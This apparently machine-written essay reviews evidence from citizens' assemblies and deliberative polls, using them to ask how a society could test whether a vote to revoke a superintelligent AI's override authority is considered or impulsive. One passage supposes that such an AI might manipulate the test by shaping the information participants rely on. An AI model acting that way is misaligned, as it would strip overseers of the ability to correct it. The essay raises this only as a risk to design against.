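# Citizens' assemblies and deliberative polls as tests of considered public opinion, and of a decision to withdraw authority from a superintelligence

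## What these bodies are, and the question of revoking an AI's authority

A mini-public is a group of citizens, chosen largely at random, who learn about a public question, discuss it and then give their judgement. There are several kinds. In a citizens' assembly, roughly 50 to 200 people meet over several weekends and vote on recommendations. In a deliberative poll, usually several hundred people answer a confidential questionnaire, spend a few days learning and talking, and then answer the same questionnaire again, without making a decision as a group. Both use sortition, which means choosing people for a public role by lottery, usually with adjustments so that the group matches the population on traits such as age, sex and region.

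In ancient Athens, bodies of several hundred people drawn by lot made many key decisions (Fishkin and Luskin, 2005, *Experimenting with a Democratic Ideal*). The modern revival of such bodies responds to a weakness of elections and opinion polls. Most people have little reason to study an issue when their opinion is one among millions, so a pollster often records an answer the respondent has barely thought about. According to Stanford University's *What is Deliberative Polling®?*, the political scientist James Fishkin devised the deliberative poll in 1988, and organisers have since held more than 150 in over 50 countries and jurisdictions.

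These bodies have so far considered subjects such as abortion, energy and electoral reform. Suppose a society has authorised a superintelligent AI, meaning one far more capable than people at almost every intellectual task, to overrule the society's later choices, and now wants that power back. A mini-public might help to show whether this is the public's considered view. Whether it could do so depends a good deal on what happens inside these bodies.

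### A citizens' assembly: Ireland, 2016–2018

Ireland's Citizens' Assembly considered five topics and spent the most time on the Eighth Amendment, the 1983 constitutional provision on which the country's restrictive abortion laws rested. *Bridging representative and direct democracy?* (Harris, 2018) traces the political pressure behind that choice of subject. The assembly had 99 members of the public and a chair, Mary Laffoy, who described its work to a committee of the Irish parliament (Oireachtas, 2017).

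First, a polling company, Red C, set quotas for age, gender, social class and region from census figures and recruited 99 people, plus substitutes, to fill them. Many other assemblies use a two-stage lottery. The organisers send out invitations at random, often 10,000 to 30,000 according to DemocracyNext's *Assembling an Assembly Guide*, and then draw the members by lot from those who reply, so that the group resembles the population. Claudia Chwalisz, writing for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), found this to be the most common method, used in 59% of cases. People can decline under either method, so selection is never entirely random.

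The members spent five weekends on the Eighth Amendment between November 2016 and April 2017. They began with the existing law and how doctors applied it. On the second and third weekends they heard experts on subjects they had asked about, including rape, fatal foetal abnormalities and the experience of Irish women who travelled to Britain. Laffoy picked these speakers with the help of an advisory group of academics and practitioners. She wanted impartial witnesses, so that members would not have to work out whose side each speaker was on. She made an exception for ethics, where the assembly heard a pro-life and a pro-choice case. On the fourth weekend, 17 advocacy groups from both sides each wrote a five-page paper, gave a presentation and took questions. Six women affected by the amendment also told their stories. The members heard 25 experts in total and spent about 80 hours on the work,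 not counting their reading at home.

Between presentations, members talked at small tables, each with a facilitator. The rules, set out in the Citizens' Assembly's *About the 2016–2018 Citizens' Assembly*, barred from the proceedings anyone who contacted a member to influence their views, and required members to stay out of the media while a topic was open. Researchers surveyed the members, typically at the start and end of each weekend, but mainly to learn how well the process was working; the decision itself came from a ballot.

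That ballot took up the whole fifth weekend. Members had already suggested what it should cover, and Laffoy and her advisers had drafted the papers. According to the Citizens' Assembly's (2017) record of the weekend, members went through the drafts at their tables and in open session, and revised two of the four before the vote. They voted in secret, and a former returning officer for County Dublin oversaw the count. They took the papers in sequence. The first was on whether the constitution should keep the provision in full, and members went on to the second, on what should happen to it instead, only because a majority voted no. Their recommendations then went to parliament, which was free to reject them.

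### A deliberative poll: America in One Room, 2019

*Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) describes the American event. NORC, a survey organisation at the University of Chicago, recruited a random sample of 526 registered voters, stratified to match the electorate, for a long weekend in Dallas. Before seeing any material from the project, they rated 47 policy proposals on immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy, using a scale from 0 ("strongly oppose") to 10 ("strongly favor"). A control group of 844 answered essentially the same questions at about the same times but received no briefing and held no discussions. If the news changed everybody's opinions during those weeks, the control group's answers would change too.

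The participants then received a booklet with the strongest evidence-based arguments for and against each proposal. Experts with opposing views and a nonpartisan advisory committee had checked it. In Dallas the organisers divided the sample at random into groups of about 13, which stayed together from Thursday to Sunday. Sessions of 90 minutes alternated between the small groups and plenary meetings, where panels of experts who disagreed answered questions that the groups had prepared. Fishkin and Luskin explain that a small-group moderator keeps the talk civil, encourages shy participants to speak, restrains talkative ones and makes sure that every major argument in the booklet is discussed. The group only has to agree on which questions to put to the panel. Just before leaving, the participants filled in the questionnaire again, in confidence.

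Fishkin and Luskin also treat the weeks before such a weekend as part of the experiment. People who know they will attend start reading about the issues and discussing them, without a moderator, with family and colleagues, who mostly think as they do.

### A joint recommendation or separate answers

Both the Irish members and the Dallas participants gave their views in secret, but only the Irish members first worked towards a common text. The OECD describes the aim of a citizens' assembly as "rough consensus", a proposal that a large proportion of the members can at least live with, and treats voting as a step towards it or a fallback. People working towards a common text have reasons to give ground, and some of them, such as tiredness, politeness or not wanting to hold everybody up, have nothing to do with the merits of the proposal. A deliberative poll has no common text, so participants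 gain nothing by giving way.

Fishkin and colleagues conclude that the poll captures individual opinions "free of social pressure to go along with the crowd". This seems too strong. In the earlier paper, Fishkin and Luskin claimed only that the confidential questionnaire "may limit" such effects, which fits the procedure better. A person who has spent three days with the same dozen people can still give the group's view in a private questionnaire. Privacy also does nothing to prevent lopsided argument. If most of a group leans one way at the outset, most of the arguments its members hear will lean that way too. Both social pressure and lopsided argument can lead to group polarization, the tendency of a group to move further in the direction it already leaned after discussion. The balanced booklet and the moderator are the defence against lopsided argument.

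Members of an assembly can alter the question, whereas participants in the Dallas deliberative poll rated what others had written. A public uneasy about an AI's authority might want to take back half of it, or all of it after two years, and a questionnaire drafted in advance might offer neither option. A deliberative poll, however, records separate answers before and after deliberation, so it shows how many people changed their views and in which direction, which a final ballot does not.

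### Taking authority back from an AI

People sometimes arrange for others to ignore their later wishes. The economist Thomas Schelling (1982), in *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command*, began with Captain Ahab in an old film of *Moby Dick*. Three seamen hold Ahab down while the ship's blacksmith cauterises the stump of his leg. Ahab knows what will happen if the wound is left untreated, and he clearly begs them to stop. They go ahead anyway, and nobody in the audience thinks they did wrong. Schelling is concerned with people who want a future choice to go one way but know that they will later want it to go the other. He uses a hotel room to distinguish this from an ordinary change of mood. A guest who expects to want the late film might book a room with a television to satisfy that wish, but Schelling has in mind the guest who asks for a room without one to defeat it. Jon Elster,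 in *Ulysses Revisited*, the opening chapter of *Ulysses Unbound*, treats such cases as exceptions to the rule that people do better with more options than with fewer.

Schelling then asked what a helper owes such a person. If we promise to stop a man later from doing what he wants, and he later releases us from the promise, must we still keep it, or may we even do so? He also asked whether a majority of voters may outlaw cigarettes to discipline themselves rather than their neighbours. The problem of revocation combines these two questions, with a superintelligence as the helper.

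No society has made such an arrangement, so this example is invented. A country sets aside a large fund for later generations. Its voters expect that some future electorate will want to raid the fund in a bad year, so they give a superintelligence override authority, meaning the power, granted in advance, to act against what people later say they want. If voters demand the money in a bad year, the AI is to refuse. Twelve years later, in a recession, 60% of voters say they want the authority back. They may be giving in to the temptation that the original voters foresaw. Or they may have learned over the twelve years that the fund is far larger than anybody will need, or that they don't want to live under such a guardian, and the recession may be a coincidence.

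An ordinary vote yields the same 60% in both cases. It shows how many people want revocation, but not why they want it or whether they would still want it after a month's thought. Asking voters whether they are sincere does not help much. The philosopher Richard Holton, in *Willing, Wanting, Waiting*, defines weakness of will as unreasonably revising a resolution because of the same inclinations it was meant to defeat, and he argues that people who give in to temptation have often also changed their judgement of what is best. They sincerely believe that the cigarette, or the raid on the fund, is now the right choice. Stricter voting rules would help only partly. A two-thirds rule still measures only how many people share a wish, and a panic can be close to unanimous. A waiting period would filter out a passing mood but not a temptation that lasts as long as the recession.

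We also can't assume that the earlier decision was the sober one. Schelling lists anger, patriotism and religious fervour, as well as drink, among the states in which people do things they later regret, and a country could hand over authority in any of them. He also admitted he was biased in siding with the self who sets the alarm clock against the self who wants to stay in bed: "I write only when I am awake". The drafters of the AI's mandate were in much the same position. They wrote it when the fund did not tempt them, and the people it would bind, some of them still children, had no say.

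### What a test would need

A usable test of revocation has to meet three requirements. First, the result must track considered opinion, roughly what people think after getting good information and weighing the competing arguments. In the example, if the recession alone is driving the demand, support ought to fall once participants have looked at what the raid would cost later generations and at other ways to get through the bad year, but if experience is driving it, support ought to hold. This assumes that deliberation weakens impulses and leaves settled judgements intact, which has to be tested against evidence.

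The test must also give the same answer when somebody repeats it with a fresh sample and different organisers. Suppose that 55% of the whole public would favour revocation after due consideration. If organisers draw 99 people purely at random and each reaches the view they would hold after due consideration, the number in favour has a mean of 99 × 0.55, or about 54, and a standard deviation of √(99 × 0.55 × 0.45), or about 5. A majority needs 50, so the sample will come out against revocation about one time in six by chance alone. With 526 people, the size of the Dallas sample, this happens about one time in a hundred. Real bodies will do worse, because some people decline the invitation and because members who talk to one another do not reach their views independently. Repetition may also fail to expose a slanted briefing book, which can produce the same wrong answer every time.

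Finally, the test must resist manipulation by the AI whose power is at stake. Existing safeguards target ordinary lobbyists. The Irish rule against contacting members works because organisers can detect and exclude lobbyists who try. A superintelligence might influence members through the information that they and everyone around them rely on, and it might start years before the lottery that selects the members.

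A test can produce a false confirmation, in which an impulsive revocation is accepted as genuine and the society loses the protection it set up against itself. It can also produce a false rejection, in which a genuine revocation is dismissed as impulsive and people who have thought the matter through remain under an authority they no longer accept. Making one error rarer tends to make the other more common. The assembly of 99 also illustrates this trade-off, if a revocation counts as genuine when more than half of the public would favour it on due consideration. If the true figure is 45%, a simple majority rule produces a false confirmation about one time in six, while a two-thirds rule almost never does. If the true figure is 55%, the simple majority rule produces a false rejection about one time in six, and the two-thirds rule produces one nearly every time.

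Which error is worse depends on what people can undo. Voters can't recover the fund once they have spent it, so a false confirmation may be final. After a false rejection, people can ask again next year, but until then the AI keeps its authority and whatever influence it has over the next test.

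## What makes an opinion considered rather than impulsive

The idea that a public can demand something it would not want on reflection is much older than opinion polling. James Madison used it in *The Federalist 63* (1788) to defend the proposed American senate. He wrote that the "cool and deliberate sense of the community" ought in the end to prevail over the views of its rulers. But sometimes people call for measures that they will later be the first to condemn, because of "some irregular passion, or some illicit advantage", or because interested men have misled them. A body of temperate citizens should then delay the measure until the public is reasoning clearly again. Madison thought such a body would have spared the Athenians much anguish, since they condemned citizens to drink hemlock one day and voted them statues the next.

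Madison judges a public decision mistaken if people later regret it, which is little help to anyone who has to decide now. If the senate blocks a measure, nobody finds out whether people would have regretted it. Madison also answered critics who feared that the senate would become a tyranny. He replied that it would first have to corrupt the state legislatures, the House of Representatives and the people themselves, and that the House could always restore the constitution with the people's support. This reassurance depends on the institution that checks the public being weaker than the public in the long run, and a superintelligence with override authority might not be.

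### Answers with no opinion behind them

Madison assumed that people have a settled view to return to once the passion has passed. In the 1960s the political scientist Philip Converse cast doubt on this by comparing the answers that the same people gave to the same political questions every two years. As Luskin, Fishkin and Jowell recount in *Considered Opinions* (2002), the results came close to a "black-white" model, in which a small group always gives the same answer and a much larger group answers at random.

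Suppose that 30% of people hold a firm view on a yes-or-no question and the other 70% answer at random, as if tossing a coin. Two years later, everybody in the firm group will give the same answer again, and so will half of the coin-tossers, so 65% of the answers will match. Public opinion will look fairly stable, although most people have no opinion. Under this model, answers four years apart also match as well as answers two years apart, because the firm group never changes its answers and the coin-tossers answer at random each time. If people changed their minds gradually, fewer answers would match after four years than after two.

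Converse called these answers non-attitudes. Some critics blamed the survey questions instead, since even firm opinions are hard to measure with them. Luskin, Fishkin and Jowell think direct evidence of how little people know has more or less ended that dispute. In the United States, roughly half of a typical sample either admit they don't know where the two main parties stand on an issue or place the Republicans to the left of the Democrats. The three authors add that "minimal attitudes", with a little thought and information behind them, are probably more common than answers with none.

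Other scholars accept that people know little but deny that it matters much. Some argue that voters use shortcuts, such as cues from people they trust, to reach the views they would hold if they were well informed. Others argue that individual errors cancel out across the whole public. In the example of the fund for later generations, 60% of voters wanted to revoke the AI's authority during a recession. If 70% of all voters were answering at random, they would split 35 to 35, and the other 30% must have split 25 to 5 in favour. The total would then favour the same side as the people with a view, but hide their five-to-one majority. But errors don't cancel when something pushes them in the same direction, as bad economic news does. If the news shifts the random answers from an even split to 60–40, total support rises by seven points without anybody having formed an opinion.

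### The opinion people would hold under good conditions

In *Deliberative Public Consultation via Deliberative Polling*, Fishkin replaces the pollster's question with a hypothetical one about what the public would think should be done if it could consider the issue "under good conditions", by which he means roughly those a deliberative poll provides. Fishkin and Luskin had earlier listed what the discussion itself needs. Participants should back their arguments with reasonably accurate facts, answer each argument with the contrary one, listen civilly, judge arguments on their merits regardless of who makes them, and consider every view held by a significant part of the population. These criteria concern only procedure, so two people can meet all of them, reach opposite conclusions and both hold considered opinions.

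Fishkin also distinguishes the public's task from a jury's. A jury decides what happened, and experts may well do better than citizens at that. His example for a mini-public is whether people should be free to wipe out a species in the wild. Experts can estimate the consequences, but whether it should be allowed depends on how the public weighs them. In the same way, economists can tell voters how long a fund will last, but not whether to keep living under its guardian. Fishkin argues that polls about general values would not settle such questions either, because words such as "liberty" are only slogans until people have to apply them to a particular choice.

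Luskin, Sood and colleagues, in *Deliberative Distortions?*, give the ideal a mathematical form. They place a person's attitude, A, on a scale from 0 to 1, with 0.5 as neutral. The full-consideration attitude, A\*, is the attitude that the person would hold with unlimited information and unlimited reflection, and they assume that it is the one most closely aligned with the person's values and interests. They then define the "appropriateness" of an attitude as its closeness to this ideal:

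appropriateness = 1 − |A − A\*|

A voter might move from 0.9 in favour of revocation to 0.7 after a weekend of deliberation. If her full-consideration attitude, A\*, is 0.6, appropriateness has risen from 0.7 to 0.9, but if A\* is 1, it has fallen from 0.9 to 0.7. Nobody can observe A\*, as Luskin, Sood and colleagues admit, so the formula defines an improvement without providing a way to measure one.

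### Why a change of mind may not be an improvement

The political scientist Michael Neblo, in *Change for the Better?*, examines an argument that supporters of deliberation often make:

1. As a theory, deliberative democracy has attractive moral properties.
2. In practice, deliberation changes people's opinions.
3. Therefore governments should set up deliberative institutions.

Evidence that opinions changed during deliberation, however much, does not show that they became more considered. That conclusion depends on what Neblo calls a "buried premise", that opinions change mainly through the mechanisms that make deliberative theory attractive, such as hearing new considerations and better arguments. If they change for reasons with no moral significance, the exercise wastes time and money. If they change because people defer to high-status members or go along with the majority, deliberation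 makes existing inequalities worse.

Neblo used data from 1995 on 270 students at six universities in the American Midwest. He put them in groups of five, without moderators, to discuss affirmative action, gay people serving in the military, and a flat income tax. Each group had to reach a decision on all three. The students also answered individually about five weeks before and five weeks after the discussion. The students at each site lived together, so Neblo could map who respected, trusted and befriended whom, but could not randomly assign a proper control group.

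After the discussion, students' opinions on affirmative action depended much less on ideology. The average difference between the most liberal and most conservative students in the probability of choosing a given answer fell from 0.34 to 0.09. Opinions also depended less on coldness towards black people, and the students who felt it moved towards the others' views, rather than both groups moving to the middle. Neblo thinks that many students had stopped asking what they preferred as individuals and started asking what the group ought to do.

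Neblo also found that on affirmative action and military service, the opinions of group members a student respected predicted that student's final opinion better than the student's own initial opinion did. Friendship and trust had no such effect. Respect mattered more in groups that had higher-quality discussions, which Neblo takes as a sign of persuasion and not just imitation. That is plausible, but he measured everyone's final opinions at the same time, after the students had lived together for the five weeks since the discussion. The influence could have run in either direction, and some of it could have occurred outside the discussion.

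The tax discussions went badly. More than a third of the groups confused a flat rate with a simpler tax code, and most knew too little to argue much. Students with dominant personalities had significantly more influence on their groups in these discussions, and members of racial minorities had less. Dominant students had no significant advantage on the other two issues. The groups and the procedure were the same for all three issues, so a format that works for one question may fail on another if participants know too little about it. The long-run accounts of a national fund are probably more like tax than military service in this respect.

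### Signs that a researcher can observe

Since A\* cannot be observed, researchers have to look for effects that weighing reasons would tend to produce. Luskin, Fishkin and Jowell distinguish gains in involvement, thought and information, but test only information, the easiest to measure. At the first deliberative poll, held in Manchester in 1994 on crime, they used true-or-false items such as whether British courts could sentence a murderer to death (they could not). A participant can score well on such items without having weighed anything, and one who arrived well informed will show no gain.

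People can also learn selectively. Fishkin and Luskin report that in the weeks before a deliberative poll on Denmark's 2000 euro referendum, participants picked up facts that suited their own side. They learned more of the facts that favoured the other side only during the poll's weekend of deliberation. A total score would count both kinds of learning equally, so it is worth checking whether people learned facts that counted against their own view.

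A link between learning and opinion change is stronger evidence that an opinion is considered. Across several deliberative polls, Fishkin and Luskin found that the participants who knew most at the end accounted for a disproportionate share of the net change. But attentive people may both learn more and be more sensitive to the mood of the room, in which case the facts did not cause the change. A slanted briefing would also produce the link, because its most diligent readers would move furthest in the wrong direction. Relying on the link also leaves out people who learned a great deal and found that it confirmed what they already thought.

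Researchers can also ask whether people's preferences fit their reasons. Sturgis, Roberts and Allum (2005), in *A different take on the deliberative poll*, complain that studies of deliberative polls concentrated on changes in the totals and neglected "constraint", roughly how well a person's attitudes fit together. Fishkin and Luskin report that relevant values and factual beliefs usually predict policy attitudes better after deliberation than before. Neblo found that ideology predicted them less well, but a general label such as "conservative" is not much of a reason for a particular policy, and Neblo's groups had to agree on a decision, which deliberative polls avoid. Researchers still have to decide beforehand which reasons ought to count, because attitudes can be consistent without deliberation. For example, coldness towards gay people already went with opposition to their serving in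 the military before the discussions. People can also choose a position first and find their reasons afterwards, and a questionnaire that records both won't show the order.

Stability over time, which only follow-up surveys can measure, helps to expose non-attitudes, though imperfectly. A quarter of people who answer a yes-or-no question at random will give the same answer three times in a row. Opinions held from dogma or habit are also stable, and a thoughtful person may change her mind because the situation has changed.

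The remaining sign of a considered opinion is that it does not depend on which small group the organisers put the participant in. Luskin, Sood and colleagues checked 2,601 pairings of a small group and an issue, from 21 deliberative polls, for three patterns that social pressure would produce. Opinions within a group converged in 59.5% of cases. The group's average moved towards the nearer extreme in 45.4%, and towards the starting view of its more advantaged members (men, or those with more education or income) in 44.7% to 48.5%, depending on the measure. The average movements were tiny. If social pressure had been the main cause of these changes, all the percentages should have been well above half, so the researchers conclude that participants were mostly weighing the merits. They do not extend this conclusion to bodies that seek a joint decision, as citizens' assemblies do.

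Their method would miss any influence that reached every group alike. A slanted booklet would make groups already on its side more extreme and pull the others towards the middle, so the average shift towards the extremes could still be near zero. Even an honest booklet steers people to some extent. Neblo points out that "balance" between the positions of experts and politicians assumes their view of what the problem is. Independence from the group can also be the wrong requirement. If one table includes a retired pension manager who spots an error in the accounts, its members should end up with different opinions from everyone else.

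### Uninformed, hasty and tempted

An opinion can fail to be considered in several ways, which need different remedies. Uninformed people lack facts that would change their minds, or believe falsehoods. Hasty people may have the facts but have not yet weighed them, often because they are angry or frightened, and time would change their minds. Tempted people, as in Holton's account of weakness of will, are moved by an inclination that they or their predecessors resolved to resist. Madison did not draw this distinction, but his three causes loosely fit it. Misrepresentation leaves people uninformed, illicit advantage tempts them, and passion makes them hasty, although some passions last for years.

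One voter can be in all three conditions at once. In the recession she might overestimate the fund, panic about her job and want the money. A good briefing and a few weekends should correct her overestimate and calm her panic, but she may still want the money.

Suppose a voter, Ruth, supported the AI's mandate twelve years ago. The proposal is now to revoke it and pay each household 4,000 from the fund. If that money stayed in the fund and grew by 3% a year after inflation, it would be worth about 9,700 to a household in thirty years. Let w be the weight Ruth gives to money for that later household compared with money for her own. She will favour the payment if 4,000 is greater than 9,700 × w, that is, if w is below about 0.41. When she voted for the mandate, her w was 0.8, so she valued the future 9,700 at 7,760 and would have left the money in the fund. She also expected that in a bad year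 she would care less about people not yet born, and she wanted the AI to ignore her if that happened.

The bad year has come, and Ruth's w is 0.3. The same 9,700 now counts for only 2,910, so she wants the 4,000. She takes part in a deliberative poll and gets every factual question right. When she learns that the fund is smaller than she thought, she lowers the amount she wants to withdraw. Her preference follows from her values and the figures. Most people at her table disagree with her, and she hears them out calmly without giving way. Six months later, with the recession still on, her answer is the same. She passes every check on the list, even though she wants exactly what she asked the AI to refuse.

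Her neighbour Daniel also voted for the mandate with a w of 0.8, and he now gives the same answers as Ruth to every question. But his w fell to 0.3 well before the recession. Over the years he saw each generation turn out richer than the last, and he came to doubt that poorer households should save for better-off ones. Suppose that Ruth has given in to temptation and Daniel has learned something. Her wish to revoke is then the kind that the mandate was meant to block, and his is genuine. Any procedure based only on what people know, want and conclude after deliberating must give them the same verdict, which will be either a false confirmation for Ruth or a false rejection for Daniel. More facts, more time and better moderators would not help, because neither of them lacks these.

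The full-consideration attitude does not solve the problem, because it depends on a person's values and Ruth has had two sets of them. Unlimited reflection would lead her to favour the raid if she started from her present values, and to oppose it if she started from her earlier ones. An AI instructed to work out what people would want if they knew more and thought longer (their "extrapolated volition") would also have to choose which Ruth to start from. It would then be judging which self has authority over the other, and Schelling's worry about siding with the self who sets the alarm clock applies here too.

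Deliberation can still help people resist temptation. People who want something badly often play down the facts against it, and a briefing can remind them of those facts. Having to give reasons to strangers may also weaken motives that people would be ashamed to state, which could explain why coldness towards black people lost influence in Neblo's groups. It probably wouldn't weaken Ruth's motive, since she can say openly that families need help now.

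To distinguish her from Daniel, researchers would need evidence about how each came to hold the wish. They could look for earlier surveys of the same people to see whether support for revocation began to grow before the recession. They could also compare voters who have lost their jobs with voters whose incomes are secure. If both groups want revocation equally, temptation is a less likely explanation, but it is still possible because people with secure incomes would like the 4,000 too.

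## Before-and-after surveys: how far opinions move, and why

Most of what researchers know about how deliberation changes opinions comes from deliberative polls. Their results are fairly consistent on how far opinions move, but it is much less clear whether opinions move for the reasons assumed in Neblo's "buried premise".

### The first deliberative poll: Manchester, 1994

Early in 1994, interviewers questioned 869 randomly chosen British electors about crime, then invited each of them to a weekend in Manchester, offering £50, a good hotel and a tour of a television studio. In April, 301 came. According to Luskin and colleagues, those who came differed significantly from those who stayed away on only 14 of 102 items, and mostly by small amounts. The clearest difference was in knowledge. On five of eight factual questions, participants were already 7 to 11 percentage points more likely to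 know the answer.

Over the weekend the participants spent five and a half hours in small groups, three hours questioning experts and two hours questioning members of parliament from the three main parties. Then they filled in the same questionnaire as before. The average answer shifted significantly on 35 of its 52 questions on policies and on debatable claims about crime.

On a five-point scale, participants' average support for sending more offenders to prison fell from 3.68 to 3.19, while support for the right to stay silent under police questioning rose from 2.81 to 3.19. The largest shift was in a less liberal direction. When choosing the most effective of six ways to reduce crime, participants lowered their rating of tackling unemployment and poverty from 3.10 to 2.35 on a scale from 1 to 4, and raised their rating of moral guidance in schools.

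An average shift of half a point is larger than it may sound. Many people start near the end of the scale that the sample is moving towards, others already hold the view they would finish with, and some move the opposite way. Luskin and colleagues therefore think an average shift of a whole point would be almost impossible to reach.

Some opinions barely changed. Average support for the death penalty went from 3.80 to 3.79, and large majorities still wanted life sentences to mean life. Fewer people changed their answers about teaching children right from wrong (33%) than about the right to silence (60%), which most had probably never thought about. A test of revocation needs roughly this pattern, in which deliberation changes weak opinions but not settled ones. But the researchers judged which opinions had been settled partly by which ones changed, so the results are only weak evidence that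 deliberation works this way.

### Net change and gross change

The average answer on the death penalty held steady even though only 58% of participants gave the same answer both times. Net change is the shift in a group's average or majority, while gross change counts everyone who moved in either direction.

Suppose 100 voters deliberate about revoking the AI's authority over the fund, and 60 favour revocation at the start. If 15 supporters and 15 opponents switch sides, gross change is 30 and net change is zero. If 20 supporters and only 5 opponents switch, fewer people have changed their minds, but support drops to 45 and revocation loses its majority.

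Han, Fishkin and Luskin argue in *Deliberation and Net Attitude Change* that net change matters more for democracy than gross change, because without it polls and elections would come out the same. Gross change is also harder to interpret. Some of it may come from the random answers that Converse described, and Manchester had no control group to show how much. If half of a sample picked one of five answers at random each time and the rest never changed, 40% would give a different answer the second time, which is about what happened with the death penalty. But random answering can't easily explain net change, because it leaves the average roughly where it was.

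Net change is common. Involve's *The impact of deliberation on participants’ opinions* cites Fishkin's pooled result from nine national deliberative polls, in which 72% of 58 indices of policy attitudes changed significantly. That is about 42 indices, whereas chance alone would produce about three at the usual 5% threshold. Han and colleagues reviewed 22 polls and found that significant net change was "far more rule than exception", although it varied with the issue and the setting.

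A significant change in opinion can be small and can leave the same side ahead. In the 2000 Danish poll on joining the euro, support rose from 45% to 56% and opposition rose from 37% to 43%, according to Involve. Both sides grew because the share taking neither side fell from 18% to 1%. The lead for joining widened from 8 points to 13, but this could have happened without any opponent being won over. At least a fifth of the participants changed their minds more than once along the way.

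A deliberative poll can be useful even if opinions don't change. Fishkin argues that an opinion people have never tested against the alternatives deserves a "deliberative discount", which should be lifted if the opinion survives serious deliberation. If 60% of voters wanted revocation before the briefing and 60% still want it afterwards, ignorance becomes a less likely explanation for their demand, although temptation is still a possible one, as with Ruth.

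### America in One Room: the shifts between the parties

Fishkin and his co-organisers tested a harder case in Dallas in 2019, where 523 of the 526 participants completed the whole process. They expected that bringing Democrats and Republicans together would move their views closer. They reasoned that people take more care to get things right when they have to explain their views to others and think those views will count. There were also good reasons to expect the two sides to move further apart, because partisans tend to pick holes in the other side's arguments and accept their own side's uncritically.

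They classed 26 of the 47 proposals as extremely polarised. To qualify, a proposal had to have at least 15% of each party at the far end of the 0–10 scale, with the two parties at opposite ends. Most of those in each party who took a position also had to be on the same side as its extreme members. Some of the shifts on these proposals were very large:

| Proposal | Party | Support before | Support after |
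|---|---|---|---|
| A government-funded savings bond for every newborn child | Democrats | 62% | 21% |
| Undocumented immigrants must go home before applying to live in the US | Republicans | 79% | 40% |
| Rejoin the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement | Republicans | 23% | 62% |
| Admit fewer refugees | Republicans | 65% | 34% |
| Keep protecting immigrants brought to the US illegally as children | Republicans | 36% | 61% |
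| Raise the federal minimum wage to $15 an hour | Democrats | 82% | 59% |

The 844 people in the control group hardly changed their answers, so the news during those weeks is not a plausible cause of the participants' changes in opinion. The party figures rest on only about 180 Democrats and 120 Republicans, so each could be off by several points.

Published counts of the proposals that became less polarised differ because they use different definitions. Fishkin and colleagues report that the two parties' average positions moved closer on 22 of the 26 proposals, although their published averages show 23. On 19, the parties moved closer by a statistically significant amount or finished on the same side of the scale. On 20, the narrowing was significant compared with the control group. Participedia, an online collection of case studies in public participation, also gives 22, but it counts significant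 decreases in polarisation among all 47 proposals.

None of these counts requires both parties to move towards each other. On protecting immigrants who arrived as children, Republicans moved from 4.64 to 6.11. Democrats moved in the same direction, from 8.74 to 9.25, but the gap narrowed because Republicans moved further. On most of the 26 proposals, nearly all the movement towards the other party came from one side.

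Participants who began at 0 or 10 moved closer to those at the opposite extreme on all 26 proposals. Some of this was inevitable, since a person at 10 can only stay there or come down. Comparing participants with the control group corrects for most of this effect, because people in the control group who started at the extremes could also move only inwards. The difference between the two groups was still significant on every proposal.

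Feelings changed as well. On a "thermometer" from 0 to 100, Democrats' warmth towards Republicans rose from 19 to 33, and Republicans' warmth towards Democrats rose from 20 to 35. In *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues followed up with both groups about a year later and found differences in how they intended to vote. The increased warmth makes it harder to tell why opinions changed. People might have moved towards the other party because they had heard its arguments, or because they had come to like the people making them.

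### Whether learning explains the change

Participants in Manchester learned a good deal about crime and punishment. The share who knew that Britain had the largest prison population in Western Europe rose from 50% to 80%, and the share who knew that it had more people serving life sentences than the rest of the European Community combined rose from 20% to 58%. Scores on general political questions did not improve, which suggests that participants had learned about the subject and not just become better at answering test questions.

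To see whether learning drove the shifts in opinion, Luskin and colleagues combined the policy questions into five indices, each running from 0 to 1. On four of them, participants who got all seven factual questions right at the end had moved 0.07 to 0.10 further in the sample's overall direction than those who got none right. That is a substantial difference, because the average shifts on those indices were 0.03 to 0.06. On the fifth index, which covered social causes of crime such as parenting and school discipline, knowledge made no difference. The average starting view of a participant's small group mattered less than knowledge did on the other four. Moving from the group with the lowest average to the one with the highest would have shifted a participant by about 0.04.

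This link is weaker evidence than it looks because the researchers measured what people knew at the end, not how much they had learned. They chose this measure since people who arrive well informed usually learn more but show little gain on a short quiz. However, it can't distinguish people who learned the facts that weekend from those who already knew them. Knowledge and distance from the group's starting view together accounted for only about 8% of the variation in how far individuals moved on punishment.

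The two facts participants learned best also support the same side, since both suggest that Britain was already imprisoning a lot of people. The quiz had no equally telling fact for the other side, such as how many burglars reoffend after a community sentence. People can change their minds because of true facts they have learned and still reach a different conclusion than they would have from another set of true facts.

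*The Effects of Deliberative Polling in an EU-wide Experiment* (Sanders 2012) tested the possible causes more thoroughly. The poll, called Europolis, brought 348 citizens from across the European Union to Brussels in 2009 for three days of discussion on immigration and climate change. A control group of 729 stayed at home. Between April and August, the deliberators' average on a 0–10 index of favourable attitudes to immigration rose from 5.47 to 5.79, while the control group's rose from 5.08 to 5.10. The deliberators also became more willing to put fighting climate change ahead of economic growth. They felt more European and had a better opinion of the EU, although neither was a topic of discussion.

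Sanders then looked for the cause. He checked five explanations:

- **Self-selection.** The kind of person who agrees to attend might be readier to change their mind. Sanders reweighted the deliberators to match the control group on political interest, gender and education, and the effect remained.
- **Knowledge.** People whose quiz scores rose more should have changed more.
- **Quality of discussion.** Groups whose members rated the discussion highly should have changed more.
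- **Conformity.** People who began above or below their group's average should have moved towards it.
- **Persuasive sources.** People who said that the briefing papers, experts, politicians or informal chats had clarified their thinking should have changed more.

For the last four, Sanders estimated dozens of possible effects on eight attitudes. Four of these effects were significant in the expected direction, about as many as chance would produce, and they formed no pattern. He also followed Luskin and colleagues in testing final knowledge instead of knowledge gain. He used the August survey for this and got almost identical results. He concluded that the event had changed people's views and that none of the usual explanations accounted for the change.

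That casts doubt on learning as the cause of these changes, but it doesn't show that arguments had no effect. All of these tests compare participants with one another, so they can only detect a cause that affected some people more than others. They would miss an argument that persuaded attentive and inattentive participants equally. If new knowledge made some people more favourable to immigration and others less so, the two effects would cancel out. Participants' own ratings are also a crude measure of what persuaded them, and Sanders had independent assessments of discussion quality for only seven of the 25 groups. Still, the Manchester result looks less secure than it did, and the case for learning as the main cause now needs a different kind of evidence.

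### Whether deliberation favours one side

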